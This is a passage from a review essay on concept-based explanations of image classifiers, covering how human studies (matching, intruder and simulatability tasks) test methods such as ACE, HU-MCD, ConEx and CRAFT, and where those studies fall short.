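Even perfect masks wouldn't reveal a feature that nobody listed, such as the jerseys that ACE found for "basketball". GPT-4o would probably describe a basketball as round and orange, with black lines. If it suggested jerseys, ConEx's coverage filter would count against them, because a jersey hardly overlaps the ball. The same is true of the hands that HU-MCD found in pictures of tailed frogs.

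Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts familiar to people may reduce the influence of spurious correlations and keep background artefacts out of explanations. This is a serious drawback when explaining a classifier, because the classifier keeps using the background whether or not the explanation mentions it. It would be an advantage only if the aim were to describe the class. They also recommend ConEx for detecting spurious correlations, which is difficult if the filters remove them first. They warn that social biases in the language model could carry over into the explanations.

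ConEx has no equivalent of MCD's residual, although in principle it could compute one from its vectors in a network with a linear final layer. A large residual would show that the list was incomplete, though it wouldn't identify the missing feature.

A more radical solution is a concept bottleneck model, which has to use the listed words. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, do this with SEG-MIL-CBM. CLIP selects likely concepts for each photograph from a fixed list, and Grounding DINO and SAM find the regions. A new network then learns to score the concepts in each region and to combine them into a class:

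logit = Σᵢ αᵢ gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the class score of region i, computed from its concepts, and αᵢ is the weight of the region. The contributions of the regions add up to the logit by construction.

On Waterbirds, a test in which most birds appear against a typical background, SEG-MIL-CBM classified 72% of images correctly in the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 65% for the best of the other bottleneck models in the comparison. But like those models, SEG-MIL-CBM can't explain an existing classifier.

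Its explanations aren't entirely in words either. Training encourages the concept scores to agree with CLIP's but doesn't force them to, so a score labelled "beak" may also respond to other things. The region weights αᵢ come from the network's unnamed features, so an explanation can show that the region with the beak received most of the weight, but the named concepts don't explain why.

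## How do researchers test whether people understand a concept?

Most papers on explainable AI don't test their explanations on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched titles and abstracts in a large database and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 mentioned anything like an evaluation with users. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people.

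The true share is probably much higher. To be among the 253, a paper had to use a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview" just after "human" or "user". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed HU-MCD, whose abstract mentions "human subject studies". *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) covers more than 300 papers that introduced a method at a major conference, and reports that one in five evaluated it with users, while one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. In *Position*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues had found. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) still cite the lower figure in *Keeping Parts Honest* to introduce their own pilot study with 33 people.

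Many of the existing studies are weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report the number of participants, and many studies asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable. Pičulin and colleagues criticise most studies for lacking a baseline or a placebo, which looks like an explanation but carries no information.

The studies of ICE, HU-MCD and ConEx are better because all three gave participants a task with right and wrong answers and compared several methods, although none included a placebo.

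### The matching task

Zhang and colleagues designed the matching task for ICE, and the other two studies adopted it with small changes. In HU-MCD's version, a participant might see a photograph of a police van with one wheel highlighted. Next to it are five groups of pictures, each showing the prototypes of one concept, such as wheels, windows, blue lights, lettering or road. All five concepts come from the class "police van", so recognising the van doesn't help.

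The participant looks only at the highlighted region and picks the group it belongs to. Anyone who is unsure may pick up to three groups, or none. The participant then marks which of the five groups are recognisable and describes each of those in one or two words.

In the task that Zhang and colleagues call "task prediction", participants predict which concept the method assigned to a highlighted region. They can do well only if the prototypes of each concept look alike and differ from those of the other concepts. If some pictures in the window group showed wheels, for example, a highlighted wheel would fit both the window and wheel groups. The term "task prediction" means asking people to predict a model's output, but participants here predict only the concept assigned to the region.

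The ICE version has five prototypes per concept, while the HU-MCD version has ten. In ICE, participants practised on five images before the 15 that counted towards the results. They described all five candidates and did not have to say whether they recognised each one.

### Turning descriptions into numbers

The descriptions are useful only if researchers can measure how well they agree. Counting identical answers would treat "wheel" and "tyre" as a disagreement, so all three studies use GloVe, a collection of word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. HU-MCD uses 300 numbers per word, but two are enough to show the calculation:

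- wheel = (4, 3)
- tyre = (3, 4)
- window = (4, −3)

The similarity of two words is the cosine similarity of their vectors (the dot product divided by the product of their lengths). Each vector here has length 5, so "wheel" and "tyre" have a similarity of (4×3 + 3×4)/25 = 0.96. "Wheel" and "window" have a similarity of 0.28, and "tyre" and "window" have a similarity of 0.

Suppose three people describe one concept as "wheel", "tyre" and "wheel". The three possible pairs have similarities of 0.96, 1 and 0.96, so the within-concept description similarity is 0.97. If everyone calls another concept of the class "window", comparing that word with the three others gives 0.28, 0 and 0.28. The between-concept description similarity is then 0.19. (The HU-MCD paper calls this "intra-concept" similarity, which is confusing because it compares different concepts.)

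A good set of concepts has a high within-concept score and a low between-concept score. The within-concept score alone is not enough, because people who called every concept "van" would agree perfectly. ICE measured only the within-concept score, while HU-MCD and ConEx measured both.

Word vectors are a rough measure of agreement. Words with opposite meanings, such as "left" and "right", often have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences. Words for different parts of the same object also tend to have similar vectors, so the between-concept score won't be close to zero even for a good set of concepts.

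### ICE: equally confident, half as accurate

Zhang and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 157 completed the study. Each person saw only one method, a between-subject design. There were nine groups, one for each combination of three methods and three settings, and they averaged about 17 people each. The classifiers were ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 for ImageNet, and a ResNet-50 for bird species.

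| Setting | Method | Accuracy | Description similarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | NMF | 74.4% | 0.59 | 77.7% |
| | Clustering | 66.3% | 0.56 | 75.6% |
| | PCA | 37.8% | 0.52 | 78.3% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | NMF | 62.6% | 0.57 | 69.3% |
| | Clustering | 44.8% | 0.53 | 75.1% |
| | PCA | 40.0% | 0.49 | 76.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | NMF | 81.1% | 0.70 | 79.5% |
| | Clustering | 78.6% | 0.70 | 75.0% |
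| | PCA | 57.0% | 0.59 | 61.1% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but the evidence that it beats clustering is weaker. The difference between NMF and clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the eight-point gap could be due to chance (p = 0.159). The clustering method also differs slightly from ACE, because it groups locations in the feature map instead of cut-out pieces of photographs.

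On ImageNet with ResNet-50, people who saw PCA's concepts answered correctly about half as often as people who saw NMF's, but they were just as confident and rated their understanding almost as highly (4.0 against 4.3). Confidence fell with accuracy only on the bird images. The between-subject design may partly explain why confidence otherwise stayed high, because nobody who struggled with PCA's concepts had seen a clearer set for comparison.

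These results cast doubt on studies that rely on ratings. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), 100 people rated how many of the concepts in an explanation were aligned, precise and relevant, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Some explanations that used the word "bird" scored highly for precision even though most of the images showed only heads or wings. Elisha and colleagues asked participants to rate ConEx's concept sets out of 10. The average scores were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for fit with the class. They give no ratings for other methods, so it is hard to tell whether those scores are good.

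Grobrügge and colleagues suggest testing HU-MCD on classes that are more alike than ships and zebras. In ICE's study, participants were most accurate on bird species, which are much harder to tell apart. This makes sense because all the candidates in a trial come from one class, so a participant has to distinguish a wing from a head but not one species from another.

### HU-MCD: recognisable but hard to tell apart

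Grobrügge and colleagues used a within-subject design, in which every participant saw all three methods. Each of the 41 participants, recruited on Prolific, completed 15 trials, one for each method in five randomly chosen classes, with the methods in random order. This design needs fewer people because it compares the methods using the same person's answers, so someone who is good at the task raises the scores of all three. But participants see the same class three times in a row, so what they learn from one method's concepts may help them with the next.

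| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Recognisable concepts | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Recognisable, with a unique description | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |
| Within-concept similarity | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Between-concept similarity | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Each method had 205 trials, five for each of 41 people, and the accuracies correspond to 144, 88 and 64 correct answers. HU-MCD's lead is far too large to be chance. It beats ACE only very slightly on between-concept similarity, but it also does better on every other measure.

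Participants recognised MCD's concepts slightly more often than ACE's, a difference that could be due to chance, but they matched regions to MCD's concepts less accurately. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class are very similar. If three of the five groups all show a dog's head with some fur, a participant can recognise each as a dog's head but can't tell which group a highlighted head belongs to.

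The descriptions support this explanation. People's words for the same MCD concept were only slightly more similar (0.41) than their words for different concepts (0.38). For HU-MCD, the difference between the two scores was 0.21.

Grobrügge and colleagues also counted only the recognisable concepts that a participant described differently from the others in the same trial. This removed about a quarter of MCD's recognisable concepts, compared with a sixth of ACE's and a tenth of HU-MCD's. But it left MCD and ACE both at about 38%, so repeated descriptions don't fully account for MCD's lower accuracy. Some of the remaining descriptions, such as "dog head" and "dog face", may differ only in wording.

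The study's setup may have put MCD at a disadvantage. Grobrügge and colleagues configured it to find at least five concepts per class because each trial needs five candidates. The original MCD experiments used about five concepts per class on average, so some classes needed fewer. Requiring at least five for those classes could have split one concept into several similar ones.

The similarity scores, however, are probably too high for both ACE and MCD. Participants described only the concepts they recognised, so ACE's score covers only the clearer half of its concepts. The samples are also small. About ten people saw each HU-MCD concept, and about seven of them described it.

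### Are the outlines responsible?

Grobrügge and colleagues credit clean outlines for the clearer concepts. Such outlines must help in this task, since one neatly cut-out wheel is easier to match with ten others than blurred patches are to match with each other. But ICE's results suggest that coarse outlines are not the main reason for MCD's low accuracy.

ICE's maps are as coarse as MCD's, but participants matched its NMF concepts correctly 74.4% of the time. This can't be compared directly with HU-MCD's 70.24%, because Zhang and colleagues made the task easier by choosing test images from the 10% that activated each concept most strongly. However, PCA reached only 37.8% with the same advantage and the same coarse grid. How a method divides the feature space can therefore make a large difference even when the maps are equally coarse.

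ICE would have been an obvious baseline for HU-MCD and ConEx, because their task was designed for ICE, which did well on it. Both studies compare their new method only with ACE and MCD. They show that concepts based on segmentation models can be easier to match than those of these two earlier methods, but not that they are easier to match than NMF concepts such as ICE's. Neither study tests CRAFT or a placebo, such as random segments from photographs of the class.

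### What counts as guessing?

A participant who picks one of five groups at random is right 20% of the time. This is the level of chance that Grobrügge and colleagues use, but they let participants pick up to three groups and don't explain how they scored multiple picks. The accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, which suggests that there was no partial credit. That leaves two likely rules:

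- **Lenient:** an answer is correct if the right group is among those picked. Someone who picks three groups at random is then right 60% of the time.
- **Strict:** an answer is correct only if the participant picks the right group and no other. Someone who always picks three groups then scores zero.

Under the lenient rule, MCD's 31% could be worse than guessing. Participants also earned an extra three pence for each correct answer, so their best strategy under that rule would have been to pick three groups every time. The rule could also affect the size of HU-MCD's lead, because people probably picked several groups more often when the concepts were confusing. This would raise ACE's and MCD's scores under the lenient rule and lower them under the strict one. HU-MCD's better scores for recognisability and description similarity don't depend on the rule, so the rule is unlikely to explain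 the ranking. Reporting how many groups people picked for each method would resolve the question.

Another problem is that ICE and HU-MCD excluded participants whose accuracy was below 20%. This is meant to remove people who weren't paying attention, but it can also remove people who tried and didn't understand the concepts, even though the study is supposed to measure whether people understand them.

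The rule also misses many guessers. With 15 trials, it excludes anyone with fewer than three correct answers, but someone who picks one group at random in every trial has about a 60% chance of getting three or more right. The guessers who stay in the study have an average accuracy of about 27%, so they look better than chance.

The exclusions matter more in ICE's between-subject design, where each participant is scored on only one method's concepts. Removing people who were baffled by PCA's concepts therefore raises PCA's average. In HU-MCD's study, a participant could fail every MCD trial and still avoid exclusion by doing well on the others. Grobrügge and colleagues also used attention checks, which identify careless participants better because they don't depend on how clear the concepts are. Neither paper reports how many people the accuracy rule removed.

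*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) went further in excluding participants. 21 people looked at five images for each of two concepts from a sparse autoencoder, one for leafless branches and one for water, and described what they saw. The researchers removed participants whose descriptions of both concepts were missing or vague, such as "I don't know" or "an object part". Those participants may have been careless, or the images may not have made sense to them. The study was small partly because the task took about 25 minutes for two concepts.

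### ConEx and its p-values

Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx on 58 people with almost the same design as HU-MCD's. Each participant completed 15 trials covering ConEx, ACE and MCD in five classes, and could pick up to three groups.

| | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.13% | 58.47% | 34.32% |
| Recognisable concepts | 70.48% | 49.51% | 62.28% |
| Within-concept similarity | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
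| Between-concept similarity | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

ConEx's accuracy is about two percentage points higher than HU-MCD's, but that gap does not show that ConEx is the better method. The two studies used different people and samples, and neither included the other's method. Both included ACE, and its accuracy differed by more than 15 points between them. HU-MCD's lead over ACE was about twice as large as ConEx's (27 points against 14), though that comparison is also unreliable.

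The ConEx table also has a statistical problem. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods were really equally good. With similar variation and sample sizes, a larger difference should give a smaller p-value. But the p-values in the ConEx paper are nearly the same as those in the HU-MCD paper, even where the differences are not:

| Comparison | Difference in HU-MCD's study | p | Difference in ConEx's study | p |
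|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE and MCD, accuracy | 11.71 points | 0.029 | 24.15 points | 0.028 |
| ACE and MCD, recognisable | 4.68 points | 0.3773 | 12.77 points | 0.3549 |
| ACE and MCD, within-concept | 0.02 | 0.4133 | 0.06 | 0.4143 |
| New method and MCD, recognisable | 16.78 points | 0.001 | 8.20 points | 0.001 |
| New method and MCD, within-concept | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| New method and ACE, between-concept | 0.01 | 0.0155 | 0.06 | 0.0149 |

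The other six pairwise comparisons have p-values below 0.001 in both papers. The problem is clearest in the comparison of ACE's and MCD's accuracy. A simple test that treats every answer as independent gives a p-value of about 0.01 for HU-MCD's study, reasonably close to the published 0.029. For ConEx's study, the same test gives a value below one in a million, but the paper reports 0.028. Elisha and colleagues may have used a more cautious test, such as one based on averages for each class. That could explain a larger p-value, but not why so many of the p-values match those in HU-MCD's study.

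The reported accuracies don't fit the design either. With 58 people and five trials per method, each method should have 290 answers. The reported 72.13% falls between the two nearest possible accuracies, 72.07% (209 correct) and 72.41% (210 correct), and the figures for ACE and MCD have the same problem. Missing answers or a different way of averaging could account for this, but the paper mentions neither.

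The matching p-values may come from a mistake in preparing the table, but only the individual answers could confirm this. If the averages are right, ConEx's leads in accuracy are still too large to be due to chance. But the table shouldn't be treated as independent confirmation of HU-MCD's results until the match is explained.

### Finding the intruder, completing the set

Besides the matching task, researchers can test concepts with the intruder task, in which participants look for the image that doesn't belong. The studies of ACE and CRAFT used this task. Its difficulty depends on where the intruder comes from.

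In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) gave the same 72 people three tasks to compare their model, LCBM, with an older one, BotCL. Both models learn built-in concepts without labels, so the results don't directly concern post-hoc explanations, but they are useful for comparing the tasks.

| Task | What participants did | LCBM's largest lead |
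|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Found the one image out of five that didn't belong | 25% |
| Completion | Saw four images of a concept and chose another that fitted | 64% |
| Naming | Described a set of images in one or two words | 0.35 in similarity |

LCBM's largest lead was much bigger in the completion task than in the intruder task. Completion may be better at separating clear concepts from confusing ones, because people must apply the pattern to a new image and the wrong options all come from the model's other concepts. This makes it similar to the matching task. However, these are the largest leads De Santis and colleagues found, not averages, and they may come from different sets of images. Each participant answered only 18 questions, nine about each model.

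People can also find an intruder without understanding the concept. In one of the study's sample questions, the intruder is the only bird, but it is also the only animal with a black coat. Someone who thinks the concept is "animals with light coats" gets the same score as someone who thinks it is "animals other than birds". A completion question could distinguish these two interpretations by offering a picture of a black dog.

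LCBM's images have no highlighted region, which makes some concepts hard to identify. De Santis and colleagues describe one concept as animals on light backgrounds and another as animals or objects on dark backgrounds. A participant who sees only whole photographs may well call both "animals". The matching task avoids this by highlighting the part of the picture to consider.

The naming task resembles the description task in HU-MCD's study, but De Santis and colleagues used a language model that represents whole phrases to compare the answers, so their similarity scores are on a different scale from those based on GloVe. They told participants to write "no pattern" if they couldn't name a concept, but don't say how they treated these answers. If they included them in the scores, a concept that no one could name would get a perfect similarity score.

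## Does recognising a concept mean understanding the classifier?

A good score in the matching task shows that people can see what the pictures of a concept have in common, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses the concept, because participants never see or make a prediction. They can match a highlighted tyre with ten other tyres just by noticing that all of them are round and black.

In HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues form the concepts and choose the prototypes from ResNet-50's feature vectors, without using the class weights. Replacing all the class weights with random numbers would reduce the network to guessing but leave the groups of tyres, windows and blue lights unchanged. The relevance of each concept would change, which at most might lead the researchers to show a different five concepts. The matching task doesn't involve relevance, so people would match tyres as well for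 the randomised classifier as for the original.

The groups at least come from the classifier's own features. In ConEx, by contrast, GPT-4o's phrases and GroundedSAM determine which segments belong together before the classifier processes any of them. The high matching score that Elisha and colleagues report may therefore reflect GroundedSAM more than the classifier.

### A control with an unrelated network

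A control experiment could measure how much of a matching score comes from visual similarity alone. Researchers would keep the SAM segments and the rest of the method the same, but compute the feature vectors with an unrelated network, such as one trained without class labels. Participants would then do the matching task with both sets of concepts. If they were right 70% of the time with the classifier's concepts and 68% with the other network's, researchers would learn almost nothing about this classifier from the task. If the second figure were 45%, the classifier's features would explain some of the participants' accuracy.

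Equal scores would not prove the concepts wrong, because two well-trained networks may both group tyres together and the classifier may really use tyres. A copy of the classifier with random weights would be a useful third condition. Adebayo and colleagues, who used such copies to test saliency maps, warn that visual inspection can favour explanations that look convincing but are insensitive to the model. The early layers would need to be randomised too. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that randomising only the top layers barely affects some activation statistics, so even a sound explanation may look similar afterwards.

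No published human study seems to have run the control with an unrelated network, although several recent studies include controls that keep the network the same. In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), some of the concept names that participants judged were random words from the same dictionary. Wittenmayer and colleagues mixed 110 random pairs of concepts with 990 pairs that their method had linked. These two controls test whether the names and links are better than random ones. *FaCT* (2025) showed 38 people concepts with and without the activating pixels highlighted, which tests the effect of the highlighting.

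### Predicting the classifier

A more direct test of understanding is to ask people to predict the classifier's answers, which researchers call simulatability. For example, someone who knows that a network recognises wolves by the surrounding snow should expect it to classify a husky in snow as a wolf.

People can predict a good classifier's answers without understanding the classifier. If a network names 90% of birds correctly, an ornithologist who names them all correctly will predict 90% of its answers.

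*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same shortcut when language models, instead of people, predicted the outputs of text classifiers. The classifiers had mislabelled half of the test texts, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, a language model given only the task description and class names scored above 70%, so it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier. Adding explanations made little difference. When the researchers hid the class names, the best "explanation" simply named the predicted class. The experiments involved neither people nor images, but they show why a prediction task needs a comparison group without explanations and plenty of the classifier's mistakes.

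An earlier study of heat maps had both. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks:

- **Wolves:** a network distinguished huskies from wolves mostly by the background, such as snow or grass.
- **Leaves:** a network distinguished two plant families whose leaves can't be told apart by shape.
- **Foxes:** a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half the images showed its mistakes.

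The main analyses cover the 723 people who passed the screening, about 30 per group. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, a heat map for each image. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without heat maps. Hiding the maps matters because a map could reveal the answer without teaching anyone how the network works.

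The utility of an explanation is the accuracy of people who trained with it divided by the accuracy of people who trained without any explanation. In the wolf task, for example, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps averaged 82.5% accuracy and those who had not averaged 61.6%, so the utility is 82.5/61.6 = 1.34. A value of 1 means that the explanation did not help.

There was also a control group, which saw maps of what stands out in an image, computed without the classifier. This is the closest any of these studies comes to the unrelated-network control, though it tests heat maps instead of concepts. Fel and colleagues later put CRAFT and ACE through the same procedure and compared them with the earlier groups:

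| Explanation during training | Wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT with a map for each concept | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

Heat maps helped with wolves and leaves but not with foxes, and the best method varied by task. Grad-CAM was the most useful heat map for wolves. Plain gradients barely helped with wolves but were among the best for leaves. Only SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was significantly better than no explanation for both wolves and leaves.

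Colin and colleagues also checked whether a standard measure of faithfulness could have predicted these results. The measure is how far the classifier's score falls when the pixels that a map marks as important are removed. It was only weakly related to utility, and the relationship may even have been negative. The comparison has only 18 data points, from six heat-map methods in three tasks, and six of those points come from the fox task, where none of the methods helped. These results are a reason to doubt that the measure can replace a test with people, but they don't show that faithful explanations are less useful.

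Colin and colleagues attribute the fox result to information missing from heat maps, since knowing that the network looks at the ears is little help if both species' ears look much the same. This doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because concept explanations did not help with foxes. CRAFT did worse on foxes than any of the six heat maps, and people who had trained with ACE were right only 47% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

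CRAFT's result for wolves is much more encouraging. By the second round, people who saw its explanations correctly predicted 97% of the network's answers, compared with 66% for people without explanations. This is good evidence that people can learn something true about a classifier from concept explanations, at least when its behaviour follows a rule as simple as "look at the background". For leaves, CRAFT's advantage over SmoothGrad was only about one percentage point.

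The results for ACE show that people can recognise concepts easily and still understand little about the classifier. In the original ACE study, people almost always found the intruder among its concepts. In this study, ACE's concepts helped people predict the wolf network much less than CRAFT's did, and they added little for leaves. The two studies used different networks and images, so the comparison is loose.

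Some of CRAFT's own human tests also measure only recognition. In one, participants saw an image crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two fit it better. Both practitioners and laypeople chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. But a narrower group usually looks more like each of its members, whether or not the network relies on that group.

Participants in the TCAV caption experiment saw only saliency maps, which casts doubt on another result that seems to support concept explanations. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) reports that people in that experiment almost always identified which network relied on the caption when they saw TCAV scores.

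### How many concepts can people use?

People who recognise each concept may still struggle to combine a long list of them into a prediction. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* with 125 online participants and a network that classifies scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens.

Their explanations add up points for the concepts in an image. In one example, a bed adds 4.2 points to the score for "bedroom" and a coffee table subtracts 1.5. A simple statistical model sets the points so that the totals match the network's predictions as closely as possible, which makes the explanation a surrogate. Participants marked each concept on a list as present or absent in a photograph, while the web page added up the points for four possible classes. They then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. A separate group saw ten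 example images for each class instead of the concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Prediction accuracy | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts present in an image that participants found. This share fell as the lists grew, but prediction accuracy hardly changed. Guessing among the four classes would give 25% accuracy. Participants predicted almost as accurately with the example images and took less time.

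Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the prediction figures for concepts from the boxes that people ticked, taking the class with the most points as the prediction, so the figures don't measure understanding directly. They also used only images for which ticking the right boxes would give the network's answer. The 64.8% therefore means that mistakes in spotting eight concepts produced the wrong class about a third of the time. It doesn't show how well people could predict the network's answer without the running totals.

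The comparison with example images is also uneven, because that group had to make its own predictions. Accuracy varied so much between participants (standard deviations of 22 to 30 points) that a gap of five points could easily be due to chance.

Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts after seeing how many predictions each one explained correctly. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%), while only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32, based mainly on preference, since prediction accuracy had not fallen with 32 concepts and they didn't test it with longer lists.

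HU-MCD's 11 to 20 concepts per class are within the limit for a single class. But someone asking why a network chose "police van" over three other classes might have to consider more than 50 concepts, while the matching task shows only five at a time.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the recognisable concepts in an explanation can reflect the data used to produce it more than the network. Their method needs a collection of images with labelled concepts, and they tried two collections on the same network. With one, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With the other, they were plaything and road.

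### Can people recognise a sensible generalisation?

The pictures that illustrate a concept rarely match a new image exactly. A mismatch may mean that the network misrepresents the image, or that it leaves out a detail that doesn't matter. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people can tell the difference.

In the study, 33 participants evaluated what they took to be an AI system that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not. There was no real system. Müller wrote the decisions and put together the concepts by hand, which made it possible to control exactly how each concept differed from the image. Participants saw 60 scenes, each with a decision and a concept made up of five image snippets. They rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100. For a scene with a person walking on the tracks, the concepts were as follows:

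| Concept | What the snippets show | Average rating, all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking, but not always on tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Müller expected people to rate generalisations as highly as precise concepts, because being on the tracks is dangerous whatever a person is doing there. Instead, people rated generalisations lower, about the same as concepts that consistently showed the wrong action. They clearly penalised concepts that got the relation to the tracks wrong. So people noticed errors in the most important feature, but their ratings didn't distinguish generalising over a minor feature from getting it wrong.

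A participant may have noticed the wrong action and reasonably decided that it didn't matter, because someone standing on the tracks is in about as much danger as someone walking on them. The labels participants wrote for the concepts suggest that many paid little attention to actions. For both generalisations and wrong actions, over 90% of labels mentioned the relation to the tracks, but only a little over a third mentioned the action.

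Agreement with the decision affected the ratings even more than the concepts did. When the AI called a scene dangerous, irrelevant concepts received an average rating of 44.3 from participants who agreed, while precise concepts received only 40.7 from those who disagreed. This is not an error either, since the instructions allowed participants to weigh the decision and the concept as they liked. However, a high rating for an AI with explanations may be weak evidence that the explanations are good.

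Müller's results also raise a problem for the matching task, which is easiest when all the prototypes of a concept look alike. A classifier that has learned the broad concept "person on the tracks" would have more varied prototypes than one that has learned "person walking on the tracks", and could score worse for that reason alone.

### A pilot with isolated parts

In a pilot study from November 2026, Tomczyk and colleagues asked people to judge bird classifiers from their explanations. They tested IsoPartFormer, a vision transformer that has to classify a bird from separate parts such as the head and wings. It is a new classifier rather than a post-hoc explanation of an existing one.

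The design addresses a weakness of ordinary transformers, which mix information from all over the image. A feature vector at a bird's head may also contain information about its wings. Tomczyk and colleagues tested five earlier part-based classifiers by covering, blurring or adding noise to individual parts in the images. Between 62% and 108% of the evidence credited to a part remained, which means much of it must have come from elsewhere.

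IsoPartFormer divides each bird into up to six parts and runs each part through the network on its own. It also processes every pair of parts together, because some species differ mainly in a combination of features. The parts and pairs form a graph, which the network compares with a learned graph for each species:

logit = sum of the part scores + sum of the pair scores.

A part's score rises with its similarity to the same part in the learned graph and is weighted by the part's share of the bird's area. If the head covers 20% of a bird and the scaling factor is 10, a similarity of 0.9 to one species gives a score of 10 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.2, and a similarity of 0.6 to another gives 10 × 0.2 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.8. The head's score is therefore 0.6 higher for the first species.

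Isolating the parts reduced accuracy only slightly (91.9%, compared with 92.6% when the same model could mix information freely). The isolation is incomplete because the model uses the whole photograph to find the parts' outlines.

Thirty-three people compared IsoPartFormer with Grad-CAM and two earlier part-based classifiers, ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer. In one task, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought belonged to the true species. In the other, they saw a single explanation and judged whether the model's prediction was correct. Each participant answered three questions per method in each task, giving 99 answers per method per task.

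| Method | Chose the true species | Chose the model's prediction | Judged correctness (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Participants tried to name the true species, and the second column shows how often their answers matched the model's. Tomczyk and colleagues treat this as a measure of how well people predicted the model's decision, but it is weaker evidence of understanding than a deliberate prediction, especially as the explanations were visible throughout.

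IsoPartFormer's explanations also do not appear to have helped people catch its mistakes. The model was wrong on 50 of the 99 questions in the first task. On those 50, people chose its wrong answer 23 times and the true species 15 times. For Grad-CAM, the corresponding numbers were 14 and 16. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer may be faithful to the model, but it is a problem for anyone who uses explanations to decide when to trust the model. Grad-CAM also did better when people judged directly whether a prediction was correct, a result that appears only in the paper's supplement.

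With so few participants, most of these differences are uncertain. For choosing the true species, IsoPartFormer significantly outperformed only PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02), without correction for multiple comparisons. It led Grad-CAM by three answers out of 99 (p = 0.81). The researchers report no significance test for how often people chose the model's prediction. The methods also presented information differently, with IsoPartFormer giving percentages and example photographs and Grad-CAM giving only heat maps. No group worked without explanations. Tomczyk and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and are running a larger one.

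### What the tasks can show

| Task | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a region to a concept | People see what the prototypes have in common | Whether the classifier uses the concept |
| Predicting new answers after training with explanations | People have learned something that helps them anticipate this classifier | Whether they know its actual reasons, or could predict it on other classes |
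| Ticking concepts from a list | People can find the named concepts in an image | Whether they could predict the classifier without the running totals |
| Rating an AI and its concepts | People approve of the decision, the concepts or both | Whether their approval is justified |
| Choosing the true class from several explanations | The explanations help people tell the classes apart | Whether people can anticipate the classifier or notice its mistakes |
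| Judging whether a prediction is correct | The explanation helps people decide when to trust the classifier | Whether they know how it reached its answer |

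## How is faithfulness measured, and can the measures be trusted?

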